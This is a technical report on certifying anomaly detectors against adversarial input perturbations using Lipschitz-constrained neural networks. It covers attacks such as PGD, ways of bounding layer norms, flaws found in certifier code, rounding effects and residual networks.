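# Certified robustness of anomaly detectors through Lipschitz-constrained neural networks

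## Anomaly scores, small perturbations and the Lipschitz certificate

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for observations that differ markedly from the norm. Banks use it on card payments, network operators on login attempts, and manufacturers on photographs of parts. Many detectors are neural networks, and it is well documented that a very small, well-chosen change to a network's input can often change its output a great deal. Such a change could let a defective part pass inspection. One remedy is to build the network with a limit, called its Lipschitz constant, on how fast its output can change as its input changes. When this constant is known, it is easy to compute a distance for each input within which changes are guaranteed not to alter the detector's decision.

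### Scores, thresholds and errors

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. It formalises this by treating normal data as draws from a probability distribution and anomalies as points where the density of that distribution is very low. In practice, the distribution is almost always unknown. There is also usually no good set of anomalies to learn from, because they are rare, mostly unlabelled, and so varied that past frauds, for example, may not resemble future ones. The usual approach is therefore to train a model on data that are normal, or mostly normal, and to treat departure from the model as the sign of an anomaly.

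The trained model assigns each input x an anomaly score s(x), which in this report is always higher for more anomalous inputs. (Some authors use a normality score, with the opposite sign.) The operator picks a threshold τ. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Deep Metric Learning with End-to-End Optimization* (2020) uses a rule in which the detector raises an alarm if s(x) > τ and treats x as normal if s(x) ≤ τ.

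A detector can raise a false alarm on a normal input or miss an anomaly, and moving τ trades one error for the other. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, to output the probability that a sample is abnormal. With the threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, the detector flagged 155 normal samples, a false-alarm rate of 3.98%, and missed no attacks. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on who has to investigate them.

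Because the operator chooses the threshold, researchers mostly compare detectors by a metric that does not depend on it, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. To compute it on a test set, *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025), which deals with the sounds of faulty machines, takes every pair of one normal and one anomalous recording and calculates the share of pairs in which the anomalous one scores higher. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can compare detectors whose raw scores are on different scales and therefore not directly comparable, as *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification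 Problems* (2026) points out.

AUROC does not determine how a detector performs at the threshold τ its operator has set. It also does not measure the width of the gap between normal and anomalous scores. *Bounded AUKS* (2026), which proposes a rival metric, observes that a detector with an AUROC of 1.0 can have a wide range of workable thresholds or a negligibly narrow one. Robustness depends on that gap, because an attacker only has to push a score across τ, and even a perfect AUROC does not show how far that is.

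### Two attacks on a trained detector

An attacker who can alter inputs may want the system to classify an anomaly as benign, or to flag so many benign samples that people stop trusting the alarms. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes both goals. The first attack pushes the score s(x) below τ, and the second pushes it above τ.

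*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of such an attack, adapting a standard method called projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score (for a normal image) or lowers it (for an anomalous one), and repeats, keeping the total change within a fixed perturbation budget ε. The budget was 8/255 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). On MVTec AD, a benchmark of photographs of industrial products and materials, a thousand such steps reduced the AUROC of the widely used detector PatchCore from 99.1% to 3.9%. The AUROC of GLASS, which trains on artificial defects, fell from 99.9% to 6.7%. These figures are far below the 50% expected by chance because the attack raises the scores of normal images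 and also lowers those of defective ones. An AUROC of 0% would mean that every normal image scored higher than every defective one.

Random perturbations do much less harm than optimized ones of the same size. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, random noise cut AUROC by 9.8 to 15.9% of its clean value, while an optimized attack with the same maximum change per pixel cut it by 64.8 to 86.8%. Testing with random noise therefore greatly underestimates the worst-case damage.

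An attacker can also pursue both goals at training time. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studies such attacks, known as poisoning, on detectors that keep retraining on incoming data. The attacker feeds in crafted sequences until the detector no longer reacts to the planned intrusion. The certificates in this report do not cover poisoning, because they take the trained network as given and concern only changes to its test inputs. If the training data were corrupt, the guarantee still holds for the corrupted detector.

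### The size of a change and the Lipschitz constant

A budget requires a way to measure the size of the perturbation δ, the list of changes to the individual numbers in the input. Three norms are common. The ℓ1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. The Euclidean or ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change.

The choice of norm matters a great deal for images. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers. If an attacker shifts every one of them by 8/255, the change has size 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm, 1.74 in the ℓ2 norm and 96.4 in the ℓ1 norm. If the attacker shifts only one number, by 0.5, the change has size 0.5 in all three. In general, a perturbation δ of an input with d numbers satisfies ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞.

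The Lipschitz constant L of a score is the smallest number for which

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant L is the steepest slope of the score over the space of inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives an equivalent definition for a differentiable score and the Euclidean norm, in which L is the largest length the gradient reaches, provided that the set of inputs is convex. L depends on the norm as well as the function. If s(x) adds up the d numbers in the input, L is 1 for the ℓ1 norm, √d for the Euclidean norm and d for the ℓ∞ norm. Some scores have no finite L. The random forest in the vehicle example outputs a step function, so its score jumps at a step however small the change in the input. Feed-forward networks of standard layers have a finite L, except for some attention layers, but ordinary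 training leaves its value unknown and often very large. The next section explains how to fix L in advance.

### From the constant to a certified radius

Put x + δ in place of x′ and the definition becomes

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm on x, so that s(x) > τ. The lowest score an attacker can reach with a change of size ‖δ‖ is s(x) − L‖δ‖, and this is still above τ as long as ‖δ‖ < (s(x) − τ)/L. Now suppose the detector is silent on x. The highest reachable score is s(x) + L‖δ‖, which does not exceed τ as long as ‖δ‖ ≤ (τ − s(x))/L. One formula covers both cases:

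r(x) = |s(x) − τ| / L.

The certified radius is r(x), and no smaller perturbation can change the decision on x. Because ties count as normal, a perturbation of size exactly r(x) cannot trigger an alarm, but it could silence one. The guarantee holds however the attacker finds δ and however much they know about the network. Any upper bound on L can replace L, though a looser bound gives a smaller radius. Using a value below the true L makes the guarantee false.

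In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that, once L is fixed, computing the certificate takes only one evaluation of the network. They treat classifiers with several classes, where the margin is the gap between the two highest class scores and the Euclidean certificate is that margin divided by L√2. A detector has one score and a fixed threshold, so the √2 drops out. Their geometric interpretation also applies to detectors. The certificate r(x) never exceeds the distance from x to the nearest input on which the decision flips, though it may be much smaller.

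Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, apply the same bound with L = 1 to an anomaly detector. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x, the normality score f(x + δ) stays between f(x) − ‖δ‖ and f(x) + ‖δ‖. The researchers remark that an attacker can then hide only anomalies that were already close to normal, because the perturbation needed grows with the distance between the score and the threshold.

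An input with a score of 3.2 and a threshold of 2.0 has a certified radius of (3.2 − 2.0)/1 = 1.2 if L = 1, but only 0.12 if L = 10. If all 3072 pixel values of a 32 × 32 colour image change by the same amount, a Euclidean radius of 1.2 covers changes of up to 1.2/√3072, or about 5.5/255, per value. This is less than the 8/255 of the PGD attack above.

Robustness requires a gap between scores that is large relative to L, so a small L is not enough. Multiplying the output of the detector with L = 1 by ten gives a score of 32, a threshold of 20 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, but the radius is still (32 − 20)/10 = 1.2. The alarms and the AUROC are also unchanged. Anyone can therefore divide a network's output by a thousand and report a Lipschitz constant a thousand times smaller, with no gain in robustness.

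Ordinary training tends to produce the second situation. Béthune and colleagues trained conventional networks on five two-dimensional toy datasets and recorded the steepest slope at any training point after 10,000 steps. It ranged from 27 to 1,421, and the outputs quickly grew past 1,000 in magnitude. With a slope of 1,421, even a score 1,000 units from the threshold would have a certified radius of at most 0.70. That figure is optimistic because slopes measured at the training points give only a lower bound on L, and a certificate needs an upper bound.

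The distance between a normal input and an anomaly also limits the sum of their certified radii. Let x be a normal input with score a below τ, and z an anomaly with score b above it. Their radii are (τ − a)/L and (b − τ)/L, which add up to (b − a)/L. By the definition of L, this sum is at most ‖z − x‖. So if images of a scratched part and an intact one differ by a Euclidean distance of 1.0, their two radii cannot add up to more than 1.0, however the network is trained. Moving the threshold between a and b increases one radius by as much as it decreases the other.

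A Lipschitz bound on the score gives a certified radius only once L has a numerical value for the deployed model, because the radius is the score's distance from the detection threshold divided by L. *ARTA* (2026), a detector for readings from many sensors over time, assumes that the score is Lipschitz in the ℓ1 norm and rescales the network's weight matrices to make the assumption hold. It then derives a limit on how far localized corruption can move the score. But the analysis absorbs factors that depend on the number of sensors into L, and the paper disclaims any global robustness guarantee.

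### What an attack test can establish

Most published work on robust anomaly detection has no certificates. Researchers instead attack their own detector and report the remaining AUROC, a measure of empirical robustness that depends on the attack. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) tested one defended detector on MVTec AD with three attacks at the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its clean AUROC was 97.7%. A single gradient step reduced it to 78.2%, twenty steps of PGD to 76.2%, and an attack tailored to the defence to 67.1%. On VisA, a second set of industrial images, the tailored attack was slightly weaker than PGD, leaving an AUROC of 62.5% compared with 61.8%, so the order of attack strength can change between datasets.

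PatchGuard, the detector that Nafez and colleagues built to withstand such attacks, shows a narrower spread. Its AUROC on MVTec AD is 88.1% on clean images and ranges from 69.2% to 74.8% under six attacks. The attacked scores are far higher than PatchCore's 3.9%, and their consistency counts in PatchGuard's favour. But when Khan and Krawczyk ran PatchGuard themselves, they got 92.7% on clean images and 68.3% under a PGD attack of only twenty steps, whereas Nafez and colleagues had reported 71.1% under a thousand steps. The clean scores also differed, so the attack alone cannot explain the discrepancy.

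Each of these numbers is an upper bound on the detector's worst-case performance, since a better attack might lower it. PatchGuard gets its resistance from adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked inputs generated during training. Brau and colleagues note that this search for the worst input is always approximate, so the method gives no guarantee. A certificate gives a lower bound on worst-case performance that no later attack within the stated norm and budget can overturn. The true worst-case performance lies between the two bounds, which can be far apart. A detector may be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. For a linear score, anyone can compute the distance to the boundary exactly, but that distance may be tiny.

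### A stable decision can be wrong

The certified radius r(x) depends on the score, the threshold and L, but not on whether the input is actually anomalous. Suppose the detector with L = 1 and τ = 2.0 gives a cracked part a score of 0.8. It wrongly raises no alarm, and the certified radius is (2.0 − 0.8)/1 = 1.2, the same as for the correct alarm at 3.2. No change to the image smaller than 1.2 will trigger the alarm. A false alarm can have an equally large certified radius.

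Certifying that a decision is correct would require the ground truth at the moment of use, and Brau and colleagues say that no current approach comes close to this. Researchers can instead compare decisions with the ground truth afterwards, on a labelled test set. For classifiers, the usual measure is certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The counterpart for detectors is certified AUROC, a lower bound on the AUROC under every attack within the perturbation budget.

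## How a network's Lipschitz constant is fixed and checked

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. If the first layer stretches a change in its input by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together stretch it by at most L₁L₂. For K layers f₁, …, f_K this gives the product bound

Lip(f_K ∘ … ∘ f₁) ≤ Lip(f_K) × … × Lip(f₁),

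where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias, which cancels when one subtracts two outputs. In the Euclidean norm its constant is therefore the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector. This is also the largest of the matrix's singular values, its stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions. Between linear layers comes an activation function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. As Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, write it out, the bound for the whole network is then the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices.

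Multiplying the spectral norms of ten layers, each with norm 2, gives a Lipschitz bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With this bound, a score 1.2 units from the threshold would get a certified radius of about 0.0012, which is too small to be useful. The network's true constant may be far smaller, because it equals the product only if each layer stretches most in the direction in which the earlier layers have already stretched a change in the input. For example, suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has norm 2, but applying both returns the original input. Five such pairs form a ten-layer network with a true constant of 1 and a bound of 1,024.

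Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, point out that computing the exact constant of a trained network is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible for large networks. The individual norms also need careful estimation, because overestimates multiply across layers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, replaced the spectral norm with simple closed-form upper bounds. These were 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer, which inflated the product by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

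The usual remedy is to keep every layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 during training. The product of these constants then cannot exceed 1, however many layers there are, so the network is 1-Lipschitz.

### Holding each layer to 1

Methods differ in how they change the singular values. The matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has singular values 1.618 and 0.618, so it breaks the constraint.

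The mildest method adds the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²_F to the training loss, where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1, so that all singular values equal 1. A square matrix with this property is called orthogonal. But training minimizes the penalty together with the rest of the loss, so W normally ends up only close to orthogonal. If ten layers each have a norm of 1.05, the product of their norms is 1.63. Penalizing the network's steepness at sampled inputs is weaker still, because it does not constrain the steepness elsewhere.

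Miyato and colleagues' spectral normalization divides the matrix W by its spectral norm, ‖W‖₂. They estimate the norm with little computation by using power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by W and then by Wᵀ, rescaling it each time, until it lines up with the direction that W stretches most. With the exact norm, the normalized M would have singular values 1 and 0.382. The largest would be right, but the layer would shrink changes in the other direction by more than half.

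Björck orthogonalization pushes all the singular values to 1. In its simplest form it repeats the update

W_{k+1} = W_k (I + ½(I − W_kᵀW_k)),

which turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. If the starting values lie between 0 and 1, they rise towards 1 and never pass it. Dividing M by its Frobenius norm, √3, guarantees such a start and gives the rows (0.577, 0.577) and (0, 0.577). One update produces (0.674, 0.577) and (−0.096, 0.674). Over five updates the smaller singular value climbs from 0.357 through 0.513, 0.701, 0.880 and 0.979 to 0.999, and the matrix settles at (0.894, 0.447) and (−0.447, 0.894), a pure rotation. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, ran two or three updates at each training step and 15 or more at the end. The penalty is a close relative of this method. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on the penalty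 alone, with the right step size, is exactly one Björck update.

Two other constructions compute an orthogonal matrix by formula. Both start from an unconstrained matrix θ and form A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley transform is (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, and the matrix exponential is I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. With θ = M, the first gives a rotation by 90 degrees and the second a rotation by one radian, about 57 degrees. The difference hardly matters because training adjusts θ. Neither formula can produce every orthogonal matrix, however. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform misses every orthogonal matrix with −1 among its eigenvalues, including a rotation by 180 degrees, and for real matrices neither formula yields a mirror reflection. The exponential also needs care when a program truncates the series. For θ = M, stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that lengthens every vector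 by a factor of 1.118.

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) keep the spectral norm at most 1 without requiring full orthogonality, and they need neither iteration nor matrix inversion. They divide each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of θᵀθ. For M, θᵀθ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the divisors are √2 and √3, and the singular values become 1 and 0.408. The bound holds for any θ. If D is the diagonal matrix of those row sums, then in every row of D − θᵀθ the diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the others, so D − θᵀθ has no negative eigenvalues. This is equivalent to a spectral norm of at most 1 after the division.

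All these methods except the penalty build the constraint into the network, while manifold optimization enforces it in the optimizer. The weights start orthogonal, and each update first removes the part of the gradient that would lead away from the set of orthogonal matrices. It then moves the weights along that curved set, for example using the exponential map, so they stay orthogonal.

| Method | Singular values it gives M | What can still push the layer above 1 |
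|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality penalty | near 1, on either side | the competing training loss |
| Spectral normalization | 1 and 0.382 | an underestimate of the norm |
| Björck, five updates | 1.000 and 0.999 | a starting norm that is too large |
| Cayley transform | 1 and 1 | rounding |
| Matrix exponential | 1 and 1 | a truncated series |
| Almost-orthogonal layer | 1 and 0.408 | rounding |

Every method in the table except the penalty gives a hard bound in exact arithmetic, provided the program avoids the failure listed in the last column. Manifold optimization also gives a hard bound in exact arithmetic. After training, the engineer can compute the constrained matrix once and store it, so running a constrained dense layer takes no more computation than running an ordinary one.

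### Convolutions

Image detectors mostly use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. A convolution is still a linear map, but with 64 channels in and out on a 32 × 32 grid, its matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns. Miyato and colleagues instead rearranged the kernel's weights into a small matrix and normalized that. The small matrix's norm can differ greatly from the full matrix's. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel on one channel with every weight equal to 1/3 has norm 1 when rearranged into a row of nine numbers, but it turns a uniform grey image of brightness 0.1 into one of brightness 0.3, so the layer's true constant is at least 3. Miyato and colleagues wanted to stabilize the training of image generators, and a fixed factor does little harm there. In a certificate, each such layer would make the radius three times too large.

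*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) avoids this error by running power iteration on the convolution itself, alternating it with its transpose. Another method uses the Fourier transform. If the convolution wraps around at the image's edges (circular padding), the transform splits the layer's huge matrix into one small matrix per frequency, and the layer's spectral norm is the largest of their spectral norms. An n × n image gives n² small matrices, each with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. Most convolutional networks instead pad the edges with a constant such as zero, which makes the split inexact. A norm computed for circular padding can't be used for these networks without a further argument.

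Orthogonality is harder to impose than a norm. According to Brau and colleagues, applying the Cayley transform at each frequency produces kernels as large as the image, so in practice the layer has to work in frequency space and compute two Fourier transforms for every input. The convolutional version of the exponential computes a truncated series for each input and cannot store the result. AOL needs little change, because its divisors can be computed directly from the kernel. For manifold optimization, Brau and colleagues know of no method that acts on convolution kernels. LipNeXt, a recent design, avoids the problem by combining orthogonal matrices across channels with fixed shifts of the image, so it has no kernel to learn.

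### ReLU and GroupSort

Even if every linear layer preserves the gradient's length, the activations between them can shrink it. The gradient lists the score's slopes with respect to a layer's units, and training passes it backwards through the network. An orthogonal square matrix leaves its length unchanged, but ReLU keeps only the slopes of units with positive input and sets the others to zero. For example, a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, but if the second unit is inactive, the length falls to 0.6. The layers the gradient reaches next cannot restore the lost length, because no layer is allowed to increase it.

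The absolute value |x| is the standard example of a 1-Lipschitz function that a ReLU network cannot represent when its weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1. An unconstrained ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), the last layer adds the two results, and each layer has norm √2. Dividing each by √2 to satisfy the constraint gives |x|/2, whose slope has magnitude only ½. No other choice of weights gives |x|, because Anil and colleagues prove that a network under this constraint is linear if its slope has magnitude 1 almost everywhere. Their result holds for any 1-Lipschitz activations that act on each number separately and never decrease.

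Anil and colleagues instead use GroupSort, which divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the gradient's length, but it is nonlinear because the order depends on the input. With groups of two, a network can compute the absolute value exactly. The first layer sends x to (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting puts the larger number first to give (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2 to give |x|. Both linear layers have norm 1. Anil and colleagues also prove that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, and that if a network has slope 1 almost everywhere, all the singular values of its weight matrices can be set to 1 without changing what it computes. Orthogonal matrices therefore have an advantage over spectral normalization, because they set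 every singular value to 1 while spectral normalization fixes only the largest.

A ReLU network with constrained weights still has a valid certificate. However, the certified radius is calculated by dividing by L = 1 even if the network's steepest slope is 0.3, so it can be much smaller than it needs to be. In a detector, the normal and anomalous scores then lie closer together than the distance between the inputs would allow.

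### Estimates from below and from above

A certificate needs an upper bound on L, but power iteration gives only a lower bound on each layer's norm. Each step computes how much W stretches one particular vector, which cannot exceed the most that W stretches any vector. Started from the vector (1, 0), it estimates the norm of M as 1, then 1.581, then 1.617, always below the true 1.618. If a program stops at 1.581 and divides M by it, the layer has norm 1.023 instead of 1. The norms of ten such layers multiply to 1.26, so a certificate computed with L = 1 may give a radius up to 26% too large. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close, and if the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch, the method may never find that direction.

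Delattre and colleagues proposed Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. The method works because the spectral norm of WᵀW is the square of the spectral norm of W, and a matrix's Frobenius norm is never smaller than its spectral norm. The algorithm replaces W by WᵀW, repeats this n times, takes the Frobenius norm of the result and then applies the square root n times. For M, the estimates after zero, one and two rounds are 1.732, 1.627 and 1.6181, all valid upper bounds. In the researchers' test, the error fell to numerical zero in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Gram iteration needs full matrix products, which take a lot of computation for large layers, but a certificate requires them only once per trained model. An engineer can therefore train with the less compute-intensive estimate from power iteration, run Gram iteration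 on the finished weights, and divide by the product of the resulting layer bounds instead of by an assumed 1.

The problem does not arise when the perturbation budget is in the ℓ1 norm, because the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is then its largest column sum of absolute values, which a program can add up. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, built GroupSort networks on this basis. The LHCb experiment at CERN adopted their network as the main algorithm for deciding in real time which particle collisions to keep.

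### A verified certifier and the flaws it exposed

A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published code for globally robust networks, a well-known method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson for training classifiers with large Lipschitz certificates. They found three ways to make the code certify inputs that were not robust.

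The most damaging flaw was in the power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it. For layers with very small weights, this addition was larger than the length itself, so the vector shrank at each round and the estimated norm shrank with it. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST) with 98.45% accuracy and repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last, which leaves the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The certifier then certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust to any change of Euclidean size up to 1.58. The researchers found successful attacks within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

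The second flaw was that the code certified the decision at every radius when all the network's outputs were equal, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. In a detector, the equivalent case is a score equal to the threshold, whose certified radius is zero. The third flaw came from rounding. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant was 0, so the code certified every input against changes of any size.

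Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that whatever the program certifies is robust. It uses Gram iteration in exact fractions and tracks the error whenever it rounds a number. On models that nobody had tampered with, it certified almost as many images as the old code. It certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, against 95.76% for the old code, and 46.12% of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at a radius of 0.141, which was 0.30 percentage points fewer. The old code's power iteration was therefore nearly accurate on these models, and the danger lay in weights chosen to exploit it. Exact fractions are slow to compute with. The bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST model and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 model, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds.

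### Rounding in the network itself

That proof assumes the network computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Rounding can add a small fixed difference between two outputs however close their inputs are, so a network run this way has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Murray tested whether floating-point rounding matters for the verified certifier. On the original models he found false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. An attack on the certified test images found none at the radii used in practice. He then altered the MNIST model by adding a million to every unit of the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic and leave the Lipschitz bound unchanged, but in floating point, adding such a large number rounds away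 the small digits that carry the signal. The altered model still had an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier passed 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3, of which 24 had a differently classified image within that distance. The same change to the CIFAR-10 model produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

Murray's solution keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and adds an allowance for rounding. Carried over to a detector with computed score ŝ, the decision on x is safe up to a perturbation of size ε if

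|ŝ(x) − τ| > Lε + e₀ + e₁,

where e₀ bounds the rounding error at x and e₁ bounds it at every input within distance ε. He also showed how to run Gram iteration in ordinary double precision without losing the guarantee, which cut the calculation for the CIFAR-10 model to 19.5 seconds.

In double precision, the rounding allowance removed no certificates from any model. In single precision, the format in which the models run, the certified share of MNIST fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%, while the CIFAR-10 share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. Checking each input against a double-precision run raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. Murray attributes the difference between the datasets to the size of the input relative to the radius. CIFAR-10 images are long vectors and the radius is small, so the rounding allowance is about as large as Lε. Detectors that certify small radii on large photographs are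 likely to have the same problem.

Neither proof covers every component a 1-Lipschitz detector may contain. Tobler and colleagues cover dense ReLU networks without biases. Murray allows biases and some other activations, but only those that act on each number separately, which excludes GroupSort even though sorting involves no rounding. His theory also does not yet include the rounding step in residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

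## Residual networks and what the identity term does to the bound

Most deep image networks consist of residual blocks, layers of the form f(x) = x + g(x). The branch g is usually a small network of two or three layers, and the block adds its output to the unchanged input, the identity term. This gives the gradient a direct path back through the network, which makes much deeper models trainable. The identity term can weaken a certificate, because its Lipschitz constant is 1 and the constant of g can add to that. But it can also guarantee that different inputs stay apart in the output.

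### The two-sided bound

Let g be α-Lipschitz, so that ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ α‖x − y‖ for all x and y. The outputs of the block then differ by (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)). The length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths and at least the difference, which gives

(1 − α)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − y‖.

The factors 1 + α and 1 − α cannot be improved without knowing more about g, because the block x + g(x) multiplies every distance by exactly 1 + α when g(x) = αx and by 1 − α when g(x) = −αx. The upper bound holds for any α. It also holds for x − g(x), whose length is the score of a reconstruction detector. The lower bound is informative only if α is below 1, in which case the block is bi-Lipschitz and different inputs always produce different outputs.

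Over n blocks, the factors multiply to (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. The table shows the result for ten blocks. Its last column gives the certified radius of an input whose anomaly score is 1.2 units from the threshold, if the score is a 1-Lipschitz function of the network's output.

| α | Smallest factor | Largest factor | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.59 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.021 |
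| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 0.002 |
| 3 | none | 1.05 million | 0.000001 |

Setting α = 1/n keeps the largest factor below e ≈ 2.72 at any depth, but each block can then change its input only slightly.

The true constant of a trained network is probably far smaller than the table suggests. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that a block reaches 1 + α only if the branch's output points in the same direction as the input it is added to, and that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If the two were exactly perpendicular in every block, the factor for α = 0.5 would be √1.25 ≈ 1.118 per block and 3.05 over ten blocks. Using 3.05 in a certificate would require a proof that the directions never line up.

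### Detectors that rely on the lower bound

The lower bound attracted designers of out-of-distribution detectors, which look for inputs unlike the training data. Liu and colleagues introduced one such detector, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), in 2020. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the idea behind the whole family. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and a last layer computes the uncertainty from distances between features. An ordinary network may map an anomaly onto the features of a normal input, and the last layer then cannot separate them. This feature collapse is also a known danger for Deep SVDD, a detector trained to pull all normal data towards one point. Residual blocks with α below 1 rule out an exact collapse.

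*Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2026) introduces a successor called PC-SNGP, which predicts bearing wear from vibrations. Spectral normalization keeps the norm of each weight matrix at or below a limit c < 1. A Gaussian process replaces the usual output layer and computes the similarity between a new input's features h and each training input's features h′ as exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²), where γ is a tunable constant. Its predictive variance grows as these similarities fall, so high variance indicates an unfamiliar input.

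In a deep network, however, the guarantee is weak. If an anomaly is at a distance of 4 from the nearest training input, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1, their features are at least 1 apart after two blocks, and their similarity is at most 0.37. After ten blocks, the guaranteed distance is only 0.004, which allows a similarity of 0.99998. At that similarity, the Gaussian process would treat the anomaly as a copy of a training example, although the features have not strictly collapsed. The upper bound is no more useful because it gives the small radii in the table. Razzaq and Zhao report robustness under extreme adversarial perturbations, but they base that claim on experiments.

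*Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same argument for a detector of photographs with several labels, but the argument's conditions don't hold there. The method normalizes only the first nine layers of a ResNet-101, a residual network of about a hundred layers, and leaves the rest with no upper or lower bound. Even in the first nine, it divides each matrix by its full spectral norm, which permits α = 1 and a lower factor of zero. For example, the one-dimensional block x + ReLU(−x) equals ReLU(x), which sends every negative input to zero.

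The detector still worked well. Mei and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images and measured the share of anomalies that were also accepted. This share was 11% lower than the best earlier method's on one set of anomalies and 54% lower on another. The two-sided bound cannot explain that improvement, so normalization must have helped in some other way, perhaps by reducing overfitting.

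### Tests on convolutional networks

Smith and colleagues examined how far the theory applies to the detectors people use. They found that most published versions set the limit on the spectral norm between 3 and 6, because a looser limit works better in practice. With α at 3, the lower bound no longer exists. The networks also reduce the image's dimension, which no bi-Lipschitz map can do.

The reason is easiest to see for a smooth map from n numbers to m numbers, with m smaller than n. Its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, has m rows and n columns, so at every point there are at least n − m independent directions in which the output does not change to first order. Many small steps of length ε in such directions, without turning back, can cover a total distance C while the output changes by only about Cε. Reducing ε makes this change arbitrarily small.

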